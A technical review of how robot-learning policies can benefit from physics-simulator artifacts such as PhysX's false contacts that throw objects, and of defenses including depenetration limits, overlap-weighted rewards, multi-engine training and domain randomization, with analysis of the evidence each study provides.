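Most of the recordings came from LingBot-VA, a model that predicts future video together with the robot's actions. It ran in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots that uses PhysX with a 4-millisecond timestep. On five tasks that involved putting objects into containers or stacking bowls, 40 of the model's 44 failures contained an artifact.

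Across 99 artifacts on the can task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 millimeters, although the can moved less than 1 millimeter in that timestep. Removing the whole overlap in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of

$$\frac{0.0215\ \text{m}}{0.004\ \text{s}} \approx 5.4\ \text{m/s},$$

and the can's velocity in fact changed by 4.36 meters per second.

The false overlap came from the size limit in PhysX's distance calculation. Version 5.3.1 treats a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ as too thin to use when

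$$|ab \times ac|^2 \leq 2^{-23},$$

with lengths in meters. This rules out any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimeters, and the calculation can then stop before it finds the closest points. It may go on to measure the overlap from the wrong side of the basket wall, which turns a gap between the can and the wall into a deep overlap. Version 5.4.0 lowers the limit to $2^{-46}$, or about 0.06 square millimeters. Besides removing the false contacts, the new limit left the depth of four real overlaps unchanged.

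### More iterations made the throws faster

The stress test with 300 can positions separated the solver's response from the faulty distance calculation. Most of the cans started in a real overlap with the basket, about as deep as the false ones. The team counted a can as thrown if it reached at least 1 meter per second and traveled at least 4 centimeters:

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Median exit speed |
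|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark settings (10 position and 1 velocity iterations) | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, 32 and 8 iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s |
| PhysX, depenetration limit 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, depenetration limit 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* suggests that extra velocity iterations may help when overlapping objects fly apart, because they remove some of the energy the correction adds. In this test, any such benefit was too small to offset the effect of the 22 extra position iterations, and the exit speed nearly doubled.

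At the benchmark's settings, the median exit speed was 0.13 meters per second for overlaps under 10 millimeters and 9.4 meters per second for deeper ones, so someone who tested the engine only with shallow overlaps would have seen nothing wrong.

Replays of LingBot-VA's episodes on the can task gave similar results. Of its 23 failures, 21 contained an artifact. With a depenetration limit of 1 meter per second, 18 of these 21 became successes, while 12 did with more iterations. The team also replayed 16 successes that contained an artifact, and across all 37 replays the can's median peak speed was 1.39 meters per second with the limit and 11.20 with more iterations. The 12 failures that became successes with more iterations do not show that the solver had improved, because a can moving at a different speed may happen to land back in the basket.

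The overall score can be misleading in the same way. In new runs of the can task with 32 position iterations for the whole episode, LingBot-VA succeeded in 52 of 60 episodes, versus 67 of 90 at the normal settings, a difference that could be due to chance. Making the can ten times heavier raised the figure to 86 of 90, which is unlikely to be chance, but in the stress test PhysX threw heavy cans almost as often as light ones. An engineer who looked only at the score might conclude that the extra mass had fixed the fault.

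### The cost of a depenetration limit

A depenetration limit slows the throw without correcting the contact that caused it. It also applies to real overlaps, which the engine may need to remove quickly. According to the documentation for the Unity game engine, a very high limit can make collisions unstable, and a very low one can leave bodies stuck inside each other.

Zhou and colleagues tested a limit of 1 meter per second on every body for whole episodes, with LingBot-VA choosing its actions afresh:

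| Task | Normal settings | Limit on throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Place Can Basket | 67 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Stack Bowls Three | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Stack Bowls Two | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Place Bread Basket | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Place Object Basket | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Success on Place Object Basket fell from 90 to 50 percent. Another model, HyVLA, dropped from 19 of 20 to 10 of 22 on the same task. The paper concludes that a permanent limit changes the task, but does not identify which contacts caused the failures. The fingers may have sunk into the objects they were holding because the engine could not push the two apart fast enough.

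Limiting only the thrown object, from 0.1 seconds before the artifact to 0.2 seconds after it, had no such side effect. When the team applied the same limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, no outcome changed. The brief limit is therefore a good way to correct a benchmark score afterwards, but it is harder to use in training because the simulator would have to detect each artifact before it happened.

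### Repairing the collision code

The team also repaired the engine itself by changing that one constant from $2^{-23}$ to $2^{-46}$ in a copy of the benchmark's physics library. They compared the repair with two workarounds, running LingBot-VA for 20 new episodes on each of the five tasks:

| Engine | Successes out of 100 | Episodes with an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 89 | 12 |
| Contacts generated only at shorter range | 95 | 6 |
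| Contact cache switched off | 97 | 3 |
| Repaired size limit | 98 | 0 |

The first workaround reduced the distance at which each surface starts to generate contacts from 10 millimeters to 1. The second switched off PhysX's *persistent contact manifold*, which reuses results from earlier timesteps. *PhysX Best Practices*, part of the documentation for another game engine, O3DE, also recommends switching it off when objects that intersect the terrain "rocket into space". Some of the false contacts that Zhou and colleagues traced appeared only when PhysX reused an earlier result, which may explain why this advice works.

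The evidence that the repair removes the artifact is stronger than the evidence for the exact gain in score. On the starting scenes scored in both engines, 8 episodes succeeded only in the repaired engine and 2 only in the released one. If the repair made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 11 percent of the time. HyVLA also improved, from 269 to 290 successes in 300 episodes, and its episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to 1. The repair avoided the side effects of the permanent limit, since LingBot-VA's score on 39 other tasks hardly changed, with 719 successes in 780 episodes compared with 721 before.

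The repaired engine also produced policy rankings closer to those on a real robot. The team tested five models on a two-armed robot, with ten trials on each of three tasks. HyVLA ranked first in the released simulator but fourth on the robot. In the repaired simulator, all five models ranked in the same order as on the robot. Five models are too few to show that this holds in general.

### Harm from an artifact is different from exploitation

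These experiments do not show policies exploiting the simulator. A policy that depends on a simulator artifact loses reward when the artifact is removed, but LingBot-VA and HyVLA scored higher in the repaired engine. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning, failed in the same way. Of the 22 failed demonstrations on the can task, 16 contained a thrown object.

Some individual successes did depend on the artifact. On the five tasks, 19 of LingBot-VA's successful episodes contained one, and 10 of these failed when the team replayed them with the brief limit. Most of the 19 were on the can task, where a thrown can sometimes lands back in the basket. A policy trained in this simulator would be rewarded for those landings like any other success and might learn to produce them more often. Zhou and colleagues ran finished policies in the simulator, so their results don't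 show whether that would happen.

### Discounting episodes with deep overlap

Another defense changes what the policy learns from, without changing the engine. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to insert pegs into holes with clearances of about half a millimeter. At that scale, a one-millimeter overlap can determine whether the peg fits properly or goes through the wall. They ran the simulator at 120 updates per second, the highest rate they considered practical, and regarded some false overlap as unavoidable.

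Their *simulation-aware policy update* measures the deepest overlap $d$ between peg and hole in each episode. It samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg and computes how far any of them lies inside the other part. If $d$ exceeds 1 millimeter, the learning algorithm ignores the episode's reward. Otherwise it multiplies the total reward by

$$1 - \tanh(d/\epsilon_d),$$

where $\epsilon_d$ sets how quickly the weight falls. An episode without overlap keeps its full reward, and one with $d = \epsilon_d$ keeps 24 percent. This discourages overlap only if the total reward is positive, since shrinking a negative total would make the episode look better.

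Tang and colleagues compared four versions in simulation, with 5,000 test trials each. They calculated the success rate several times, first counting every insertion and then only those whose overlap stayed below a given depth, down to half a millimeter:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No use of overlap | never above 40% |
| Ignore deep overlaps only | never above 40% |
| Weight by overlap only | never above 40% |
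| Both together | 84.9–87.6% |

The combined version clearly produced a better policy, but the comparison does not show that it removed an exploit. If the first version had learned to push pegs through walls, its success rate should have been high when every insertion counted and much lower under the stricter count. Instead it stayed below 40 percent throughout. Tang and colleagues may have helped the policy learn mainly by removing misleading episodes from training.

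It is also unclear why each half of the method achieved so little alone. The paper describes testing each policy with five random seeds but does not mention repeated training runs, so chance in training may account for part of the gap. Policies trained with the full method completed 100 of 120 insertions on the real robot. The team did not test the other versions there, so we don't know how much the overlap rule contributed to that result.

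The rule would not have caught the basket fault, because it measures overlap from the shapes of the parts, not from the contacts the engine reports. In most of the traced throws, the can and the wall were apart when the engine reported an overlap, so the rule would have measured zero depth and the episode would have kept its full reward. A check for sudden changes in speed, like SimuGuard's, would suit that fault better. It could discount flagged episodes during training in the same way, although its false alarms would also discard some valid experience.

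## Training and testing in more than one physics engine

Randomizing friction or mass does not change an engine's contact solver, integrator or collision code, so a fault there, like the one that threw the cans, is present in every episode. Training in several engines at once varies that code. A policy that exploits an artifact found in only one engine gets no reward from it in the others, even if nobody knows the artifact exists.

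If a policy trains for equal time in $N$ engines and an exploit works in only one of them, the exploit succeeds in $1/N$ of episodes. With the rewards used earlier (10 where the exploit works, 0 where it fails, 6 for an honest gait), two engines are enough for the honest gait to be the better choice. If the exploit earned 60 where it works, more than ten engines would be needed. As before, this holds only if the policy cannot tell which engine it is in.

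### Gaits evolved in several engines

Boeing (2009), in *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer*, started from Jakobi's distinction between the parts of a simulator that reflect reality and the arbitrary parts that fill the gaps. In Jakobi's method, the designer had to sort these parts by hand. Boeing proposed comparing independent engines instead, so that a controller may rely on the results they agree on, while their differences supply the random variation. Boeing's software gave engineers a single interface to 13 engines, and none of them proved adequate in every respect in tests.

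Boeing was worried about evolved gaits that drove a foot deep into the floor, so that the engine's correction threw the robot forward or upward. Because each engine corrects overlap differently, Boeing thought it very unlikely that one gait could benefit from this in all of them.

The test used Andy 2, a two-legged robot about 35 centimeters tall. A genetic algorithm evolved a population of 100 gaits for 500 generations and scored them in several engines. Gaits consistently scored higher in some engines than in others, so Boeing put the scores on a common scale before adding them. A gait that broke a basic rule in any engine, for instance by letting the torso hit the ground, scored zero overall. This zero-score rule is stricter than averaging and closer to Jakobi's requirement that a controller succeed in every trial.

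All eight gaits evolved this way walked on the real robot, and six of them performed about as well as a gait designed by hand. Of eight gaits each evolved in a single engine, one walked and another sometimes managed half a step. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large. But Boeing did not evolve gaits in a single engine with randomized parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether using different engines mattered or whether any variation would have helped. The conference paper *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap* (Boeing and Bräunl, 2012) later proposed the method.

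### PolySim

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. It runs Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis in parallel and trains a single policy on data from all three. It matches friction, motor gains, gravity, timestep and the robot description as closely as the engines allow, so the remaining differences should come mainly from the contact solvers and integrators.

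The team trained policies to imitate 14 recorded motions and then tested them in MuJoCo, which they had left out of training. An attempt failed if the robot's body parts were, on average, more than half a meter from the reference motion at any point. The success rates below are in parentheses where the test engine was also a training engine:

| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in MuJoCo |
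|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| Isaac Gym | (100%) | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | (95.7%) | 3.6% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0% | (100%) | 10.0% |
| All three | (92.9%) | (100%) | 56.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 52.8 percentage points compares training in all three engines with training in Isaac Sim, the weakest single engine. Compared with Isaac Gym, the gain is 6.4 points, slightly less than the weight of one of the 14 motions in the average. Using more engines does not always help, since training in Isaac Sim and Genesis together did far worse in MuJoCo than training in Isaac Gym alone. The best evidence for combining engines comes from the tests in Isaac Gym, where training in both Isaac Sim and Genesis reached 40 percent and training in either one alone reached no more than 15 percent.

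It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the solvers. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both run on PhysX, yet policies rarely transferred from Isaac Sim to Isaac Gym. Genesis has a MuJoCo-style solver, but policies trained in Genesis mostly failed in MuJoCo. Engine versions, default settings and details of the robot model may account for many of the failures.

Lei and colleagues compared their method with parameter randomization on one motion, called Kobe. Policies trained with randomization in Isaac Gym alone or Isaac Sim alone succeeded in 10 percent of attempts in MuJoCo. Training in both engines also gave 10 percent, and adding Genesis raised the figure to 100 percent. The comparison does not include a policy trained with randomization in Genesis alone, so the improvement could be due to using three engines or to something specific to Genesis. It also covers only one motion, which is limited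 evidence.

The engines have to run in parallel. When the team trained policies in one engine after another, later training partly erased what the policies had learned. On a set of five motions, training in sequence on three engines instead of two lowered the success rate in Isaac Gym by 10.7 points, and the success rate in MuJoCo fell below that of single-engine training.

One training iteration took 5.0 seconds with all three engines, 0.3 seconds longer than with Genesis alone, the slowest of the three. Other combinations took 0.1 or 0.2 seconds longer than their slowest engine alone. Isaac Gym alone took 2.1 seconds, so switching from it to all three engines would make each iteration 2.4 times as long.

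### Testing PolySim's theorem

The paper also presents a proof that a mixture of engines has a smaller gap to reality than any single engine. For each state $s$ and action $a$, let $T_0$ be the real probabilities of the next state and $T_i$ the probabilities in engine $i$. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between two distributions is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The worst error of engine $i$ is then

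$$\Delta_i = \sup_{s,a} W_1\big(T_0(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T_i(\cdot \mid s,a)\big).$$

For any policy, the simulated and real returns differ by at most $C\Delta_i$, where the constant $C$ depends on how sharply the return varies with the state and how far ahead the policy looks. The mixture

$$T_Q = \sum_i w_i T_i$$

picks an engine at random at every step, engine $i$ with probability $w_i$. If some choice of weights brings the worst error of $T_Q$ below every $\Delta_i$, the mixture has a lower bound than any single engine.

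Lei and colleagues assume that such weights exist. The assumption would be false if one engine were exact, because its $\Delta_i$ would be zero. Giving weight to any inexact engine would then only add error. The proof also uses the best possible weights, which nobody can compute without knowing the real dynamics.

The paper illustrates the assumption with a picture in which the engines surround reality, so that a blend of them lands closer to it. That picture is misleading when the real outcome is not random. Suppose a foot really rebounds 10 millimeters, while one engine gives 8 and another gives 12. The average is exactly right, but the mixture never produces it. It gives 8 half the time and 12 the other half, so it is off by 2 millimeters, like each engine alone. In general, if reality has only one outcome for a given state and action,

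$$W_1(T_0, T_Q) = \sum_i w_i\, W_1(T_0, T_i),$$

and the mixture is never closer than the best engine for that state and action.

The assumption can still hold if engines go wrong in different situations. If one engine is off by 4 millimeters at landings and exact during sliding, and another is the reverse, an equal mixture is off by 2 millimeters in both, which halves the worst error. It is plausible that real engines differ in this way. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) found that different engines did better in different scenarios even after tuning their parameters, and in Boeing's tests no engine modeled both friction and collisions accurately.

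Even then, a lower upper bound does not guarantee a smaller gap. To rule this problem out, the proof relies on the claim that some policy comes arbitrarily close to the single-engine bound. The theorem requires this claim to hold for every set of policies, which it cannot. For example, if the set contains only a policy that stands still, even a poor engine may predict its return almost perfectly.

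The theorem also describes a different procedure from the one the team used. In PolySim, each simulated robot stays in its own engine, and training maximizes the average return across engines. Peng and colleagues used the same objective, but PolySim also varies the engine. Suppose an exploit needs the same artifact at ten consecutive steps and works in only one of two engines. If an engine were drawn at random at every step, the exploit would succeed about once in a thousand tries. When each robot stays in one engine, it succeeds in half of all episodes, and a policy with memory has time to identify those episodes.

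For average returns, the same reasoning guarantees only that the gap is at most the weighted average of the engines' gaps, which is never smaller than the best engine's gap. The actual gap may be smaller, because one engine may overestimate a policy's return while another underestimates it. Switching engines at every step would match the theorem better, but it would require copying the full state of the robot and its contacts between engines, and PhysX cannot exactly restore even its own saved states once bodies touch.

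### Spongy contact in a soft-robot simulator

*Rapidly Learning Soft Robot Control via Implicit Time-Stepping* (Choi, Tong and Huang, 2025) shows the effect of a single difference between engines more clearly. It compares two soft-robot simulators, Elastica and DisMech, on a flexible arm one meter long and 10 centimeters thick. In one task the arm had to pass through a 12-centimeter gap, and in another it had to get past eight randomly placed obstacles. The team trained five policies per task in each simulator and ran every policy in both simulators.

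The simulators handle contact differently. In Elastica, obstacles were spongy: resistance began slightly above the surface, and the arm could still sink noticeably into it. DisMech's resistance rises more steeply, and the team had tuned it until contact looked rigid. The average returns were:

| Trained in | Tested in | Tight gap | Random obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastica | Elastica | 41.2 | 27.5 |
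| Elastica | DisMech, rigid contact | below zero | over 40% lower |
| Elastica | DisMech, softened contact | 40.3 | 27.3 |
| DisMech | DisMech, rigid contact | 40.9 | 27.2 |
| DisMech | Elastica | 40.7 | 28.1 |

The policies trained in Elastica failed when contact became rigid and recovered when Choi and colleagues softened it again, so they depended on soft contact. Whether that softness is an artifact depends on the real arm and obstacles, which the team did not test. The recovered scores show that the two simulators can be made to agree, but not that these policies would work against hard obstacles.

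Policies trained with rigid contact needed no adjustment in Elastica. An arm that can thread the gap without pressing into its walls can still do so when the walls yield under pressure. This favors training in the engine with stricter contact, at least for this kind of task. The rule is not general, because the humanoids described earlier trained on firm ground and fell within seconds on a soft, uneven surface.

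### Errors that a second engine shares

A team that trains in one engine can still use another as a test. Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, evolved kicks for the small humanoid robot Nao in the V-REP simulator with the Bullet engine, then ran them in Webots, a simulator that uses the ODE engine. Of ten kicks that worked in V-REP, five were stable in Webots, and four of those five were also stable on the real robot. Of the five that were unstable in Webots, only one produced an effective kick on the real robot, which became unsteady toward the end. The second simulator was a useful filter in this small sample, but V-REP's model of the robot had known errors in its centers of mass, so the test may have caught those as well as faults in the physics.

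The documentation for ProtoMotions, a framework for training simulated humanoids, recommends a similar check in *Domain Randomization & Sim2Sim*. Users train a policy with randomized parameters in Isaac Gym and test it in Newton. According to the developers, a policy that works in both has learned robust dynamics rather than overfitting to Isaac Gym. Passing the test rules out dependence on anything found only in Isaac Gym, but the policy may still rely on an error that both engines share.

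A failure in a second engine is also ambiguous, because the engine itself may be at fault. The developers warn that Newton may show artifacts because they have not spent much time tuning its solver. Settings can also cause failures, as the missing rotor inertia did for *SKooP*. Engines also combine friction coefficients differently. ProtoMotions gives the robot a coefficient between 0.6 and 3.0 and the floor 0.01, and Isaac Gym averages the two, for an effective range of about 0.3 to 1.5. MuJoCo uses the larger value by default, which would roughly double the friction unless the user corrected for it.

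Engines often share errors because they share code or inputs. ProtoMotions' version of Newton is based on MuJoCo, so passing a test in both Newton and MuJoCo is weaker evidence than passing it in two unrelated engines. If every engine loads the same robot description, an incorrect mass in that description affects all of them. PolySim deliberately gives its engines the same timestep and motor model, which makes the engines easier to compare but means they share any errors in those settings. Repeating the test with a smaller timestep can expose some of these errors.

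Even engines with separate code can produce similar artifacts. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, a can overlapped the floor of a basket, and MuJoCo and Bullet pushed it out at nearly the same speed. A gait that gains speed by pressing a foot into the floor might therefore work in both, despite Boeing's expectation.

In Boeing's second experiment, a small submarine, the Mako, had to follow a pool wall at a distance of one meter. Some simulations applied drag and lift directly to the hull and ignored the wall's effect on the water, while others modeled the water as moving particles. A controller evolved with one water model could do well in several engines that used the same model and then fail in the pool. A controller evolved with both water models kept the submarine close to the wall in all five trials.

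## What transfer experiments show about randomization

Most of the evidence for randomization comes from running trained policies on real robots. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2020, and a few from 2026 test related questions on newer robots. In most of them, policies trained with randomization did better on the robot. However, the experiments measured success on the robot, which can improve even if a policy relies on simulator artifacts as much as before.

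### Pushing a puck (2017)

Peng and colleagues trained a seven-joint Fetch arm to push a puck to within 7 centimeters of a target. They randomized 95 parameters, some very widely. For example, each link's mass ranged from a quarter to four times its nominal value. They had calibrated the simulator only roughly, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently given the same commands.

| Policy | Randomization in training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
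|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | none | 0% | 10 |
| No memory | all | 67% | 12 |
| Memory | all | 89% | 28 |
| Memory | all except link mass | 64% | 22 |
| Memory | all except puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| Memory | all except action timing | 29% | 17 |
| Memory | all except sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

Randomization clearly helped the policy without memory. The team did not report real-world trials of a policy with memory but no randomization, so the table does not fully separate the effects of memory and randomization.

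When the team varied the parameters in simulation, the unrandomized policy succeeded in only 51 percent of episodes, although the engine and its artifacts were the same as in training. Wrong parameters could therefore explain much of its failure on the real arm.

The largest drops in success rate came from holding the action timing constant and leaving out the sensor noise. Varying the timing and adding noise prepare a policy for delays and inaccurate measurements, but do not change how the engine resolves contact. The policy with memory still succeeded 91 percent of the time when a packet of chips was stuck under the puck, altering its friction.

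### Turning a block in a robot hand (2018)

At OpenAI, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a humanlike robot hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or completed 50 rotations. The team trained five policies, each with a different set of randomizations, and ran each policy ten times on the real hand. They interleaved the trials so that any change in the hand during testing would affect all five policies.

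| Randomization in training | Median rotations | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| All except sensor noise | 8.5 | 1 and 45 |
| All except physics parameters | 2 | 1 and 7 |
| All except unmodeled effects | 2 | 0 and 16 |
| None | 0 | 0 and 6 |

The "unmodeled effects" include play in the motors, delayed and noisy actions, lost tracking markers, and small random forces on the block. Leaving them out lowered the median as much as leaving out the variation in mass, friction and other physics parameters. Each row covers only one policy, so an unlucky training run could explain part of any single difference, but the gap between all randomizations and none is large.

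A policy trained with full randomization but no memory had a median of only 3.5 rotations. The team tested it separately, and repairs sometimes changed the hand between sessions, so the comparison with 13 is less reliable than those in the table. Policies without memory often got stuck and ran out of time.

After the policy had handled the block for five seconds, the team could in 80 percent of cases tell from the policy's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average. A policy with such a memory might also recognize the simulators in which an exploit works.

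### Memory and randomization on a biped (2020)

Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, trained controllers for Cassie, a two-legged robot. Unlike the hand experiment, this one repeated the training itself. The team trained ten policies of each type from different random seeds and counted how many could walk on the real robot for 40 seconds:

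| | Without randomization | With randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| No memory | 1 of 10 | too shaky to test safely |

The difference between 2 and 10 is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also shows that memory and randomization worked well only together. The team suspected that a policy without memory could not learn under such aggressive randomization.

One result looks like simulator exploitation. When trained without randomization, policies with memory earned much more reward in simulation than memoryless policies, but they did not walk for longer on the robot, averaging 11.7 seconds against 12.3. Siekmann's team concluded that the policies with memory had overfitted to the simulated physics.

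Overfitting to wrong parameters would produce the same result, however. The team believed the simulated robot's center of mass was in the wrong place, so they randomized its position especially widely. They also ran the policies in simulation with ten randomly drawn sets of parameters. In four of the ten, the policies with memory that were trained without randomization stayed up for less than two seconds on average. The engine had not changed, so the new parameters alone were enough to make them fall.

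### Transfer without randomization (2020)

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) found that randomization is sometimes unnecessary. The team trained trotting and pacing policies for Laikago, a four-legged robot, in Isaac Gym with fixed parameters. The real robot walked straight away with these policies. It stayed upright with at least 8 kilograms of extra load and with 16 milliseconds of added delay, although the team tested only one policy per gait on hardware.

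An earlier project with the same robot had reported that direct transfer failed. Xie's team traced the difference in results to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, which the earlier project had not provided. Their motors also followed the target angles more loosely, with a position gain of 40 instead of 220.

When the team removed the velocity estimate, the pacing robot often fell sideways. Raising the gain to 160 made the trotting robot move stiffly and sometimes kick backward because a foot had not landed at the expected time. Randomizing mass, inertia, motor gain and delay fixed neither problem.

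Randomizing delay alone made policies tolerate longer delays. Policies trained without it failed above 17 milliseconds, while a policy trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds worked at 32, both in simulation and on the robot. The real system's delay was usually below 4 milliseconds, so this robot did not need the extra tolerance. Xie and colleagues recommend randomizing only the parameters that tests have shown to matter.

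The successful transfer also suggests that these policies did not rely heavily on Isaac Gym's artifacts, even though nothing in training had discouraged such reliance. This may be because the policies were rewarded for imitating a roughly sketched gait, so strange motions that exploited the engine would have earned little extra reward.

### Random forces (2020)

*Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared parameter randomization with another way to disturb a simulation, *random force injection*. This method keeps every physics parameter fixed and adds a zero-mean random force to each joint, and to any loose object, at every timestep. It needed 7 to 13 settings and a few hours of tuning, while the paper's parameter randomization needed 31 to 67 settings and several days.

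They tested both on a Sawyer arm with three tasks: reaching a point, pushing a block, and tilting a plate so that an object slid to a target. They made 469 real runs in total. For policies without memory, each reaching or pushing figure below covers 21 runs, and each sliding figure covers 7:

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Object fell off the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
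| Randomized parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 71% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

Training with random forces gave the highest success rate on every task. On the pushing task, however, the policy trained with randomized parameters succeeded in only 55 percent of its own simulated episodes, while the one trained with random forces succeeded in all of them. Parameter randomization had made the task harder to learn, so that policy's low score on the robot partly reflects incomplete training. The team also deliberately limited the tuning for each task.

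Memory mostly hurt performance in these experiments, unlike in those with the hand and Cassie. With randomized parameters, adding memory lowered the success rate on the reaching task from 62 to 14 percent. The team suggests that episodes of six to eight seconds may be too short for a policy to learn about its surroundings, or that the policies with memory needed more tuning.

Random forces are a useful comparison because they have the same statistics in every episode, like the constant noise Jakobi warned about. They may spoil an exploit that needs very precise timing, but they should do little against an artifact that is always present. If they improve transfer this much, the improvement probably has another cause, such as practice at recovering from unexpected motion.

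### Ablations from 2026

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation of friction randomization with Go2, a four-legged robot. They trained two policies with randomized body properties, such as mass and center-of-mass position. Floor friction varied between 0.6 and 1.0 for one policy and was fixed at 1.0 for the other.

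On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell in three of ten trials after training with fixed friction and in none after training with randomized friction. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. On carpet, the two policies performed about equally well. This pattern fits parameter error, since the wet sheet was presumably more slippery than any surface the fixed-friction policy was trained on.

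The team also tested a policy trained without any randomization in an indoor imitation of the lunar surface. It did well on flat ground but fell in nine of ten trials when walking across the side of a slope. It had trained only on flat ground, so a simulator artifact may not have caused the falls. A policy that had trained on slopes either crossed or stopped partway and stayed upright.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* compared three defenses on a real 180-centimeter humanoid robot. Policies trained with randomized parameters, random forces, or extra torques from a randomly drawn neural network all walked about equally well on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor.

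On a soft gym mat, all the policies trained with randomized parameters fell, while some of those trained with random forces and all of those trained with the network's torques crossed. Every policy in the experiment was trained with a defense, so the results show how the defenses compare but not how much any of them helped on the ordinary floor.

A further test in Isaac Gym used 2,048 simulated robots with randomized parameters. The policies trained with the network's torques completed 99.7 percent of the episodes, although their training had varied only the delay and none of the physics parameters. Policies trained on the test's parameter ranges completed 94.1 percent. Policies can therefore learn to tolerate wrong parameters by training on quite different disturbances, which makes it harder to tell from a transfer result what a defense has changed.

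### Why better transfer is indirect evidence

A policy can lose reward on a real robot for several reasons. If their effects simply add up, then

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{artifacts}} + L_{\text{parameters}} + L_{\text{delays and sensors}}.$$

Suppose a policy scores 100 in simulation and 20 on the robot. Of the 80 points lost, artifacts account for 10, wrong parameters for 50, and delays and sensor noise for 20. A defense that removes only the last two losses raises the robot's score from 20 to 90. The policy still depends on artifacts as much as before, despite the large improvement in its score.

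The experiments fit this explanation well. For the puck, timing and sensor noise were the most important settings. For the hand, simulated delays, motor play and similar effects mattered as much as the physics parameters. The policies for the puck and for Cassie failed in the engine they were trained in when only the parameters changed. Artifacts may also have contributed, but the results can be explained without them.

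Similar scores in simulation and reality are stronger evidence that a policy doesn't depend on simulator artifacts. Peng's randomized policy with memory succeeded in 91 percent of simulated episodes and 89 percent of real ones, so it could do the task without them. Randomization may not be the reason, however, because the policies trained without it might never have used an artifact either. The evidence is weaker for the robot hand policy, whose median fell from 50 rotations in simulation to 13 in reality.

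### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would measure dependence on artifacts in simulation, where an experimenter can change the physics and leave everything else alone. It would begin by training policies under several conditions:

- fixed parameters and ordinary solver settings, with no defense;
- randomized mass, friction and motor gains;
- random forces with fixed parameters;
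- a smaller timestep and a stricter contact solver;
- several physics engines.

All conditions would use the same task, reward, control interval and amount of experience. Each condition would need about ten training runs, as in the Cassie experiment, because thousands of test episodes with one policy cannot show how much results vary between training runs.

The experimenter would then freeze every policy and run it in four simulators. The first has the ordinary settings and nominal parameters. The second changes only the parameters, for example with a heavier robot and a more slippery floor. The third keeps the parameters but uses a much smaller timestep and more solver iterations. The fourth is an engine that no policy trained in, with friction, rotor inertia and other parameters matched as closely as possible. Without that matching, a missing rotor inertia like the one in *SKooP* could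 look like dependence on an artifact.

For a defense $d$ and a changed simulator $t$, let $R_d$ be the average reward under ordinary settings and $R_d^{t}$ the average after the change. The loss is

$$L_d^{t} = R_d - R_d^{t},$$

and the benefit of the defense is the loss without any defense minus the loss with it:

$$B_d^{t} = L_{\text{none}}^{t} - L_d^{t}.$$

If the undefended policies' reward drops from 100 to 60 under the refined solver and the randomized policies' reward drops from 90 to 85, the benefit is 35, the difference between the two drops. The rewards themselves also matter, because the reward of a policy that never learned the task is already low and can't drop much.

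Each explanation predicts a different pattern for the randomized policies:

| Effect of randomization | Loss with wrong parameters | Loss with refined solver | Loss in second engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tolerance of wrong parameters | smaller | unchanged | unchanged if parameters match |
| Less reliance on numerical error | unchanged | smaller | usually smaller |
| Less reliance on a structural fault | unchanged | unchanged | smaller if the second engine lacks the fault |

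The second engine is a more informative test of policies trained with a smaller timestep and a stricter solver. The refined solver is not a fair test of these policies because it resembles their training.

A smaller performance loss could still be misleading. A refined solver slightly changes how feet land and bounce, and a randomized policy may handle such changes better simply because it is more adaptable. The experiment should therefore also measure the artifact under the ordinary settings, such as by tracking mechanical energy that the motors did not supply. If randomized policies gain less of this energy than undefended ones, training has reduced the exploit and not only the performance lost when the exploit stops working.

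SimuGuard, the tool Zhou and colleagues used to trace the thrown cans, could do part of this work for contact artifacts. It tracks the objects a robot handles, so a walking robot would need a version that tracks the robot's own body.

The test also needs a task in which undefended policies exploit the simulator. If they perform no worse under the refined solver, a defense has no dependence to remove, and this might well be true of the Laikago policies. Objects with hinges or sliding parts may be a better choice. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) reports that policies trained on such objects sometimes succeeded through simulator artifacts, even when the motion was physically implausible.

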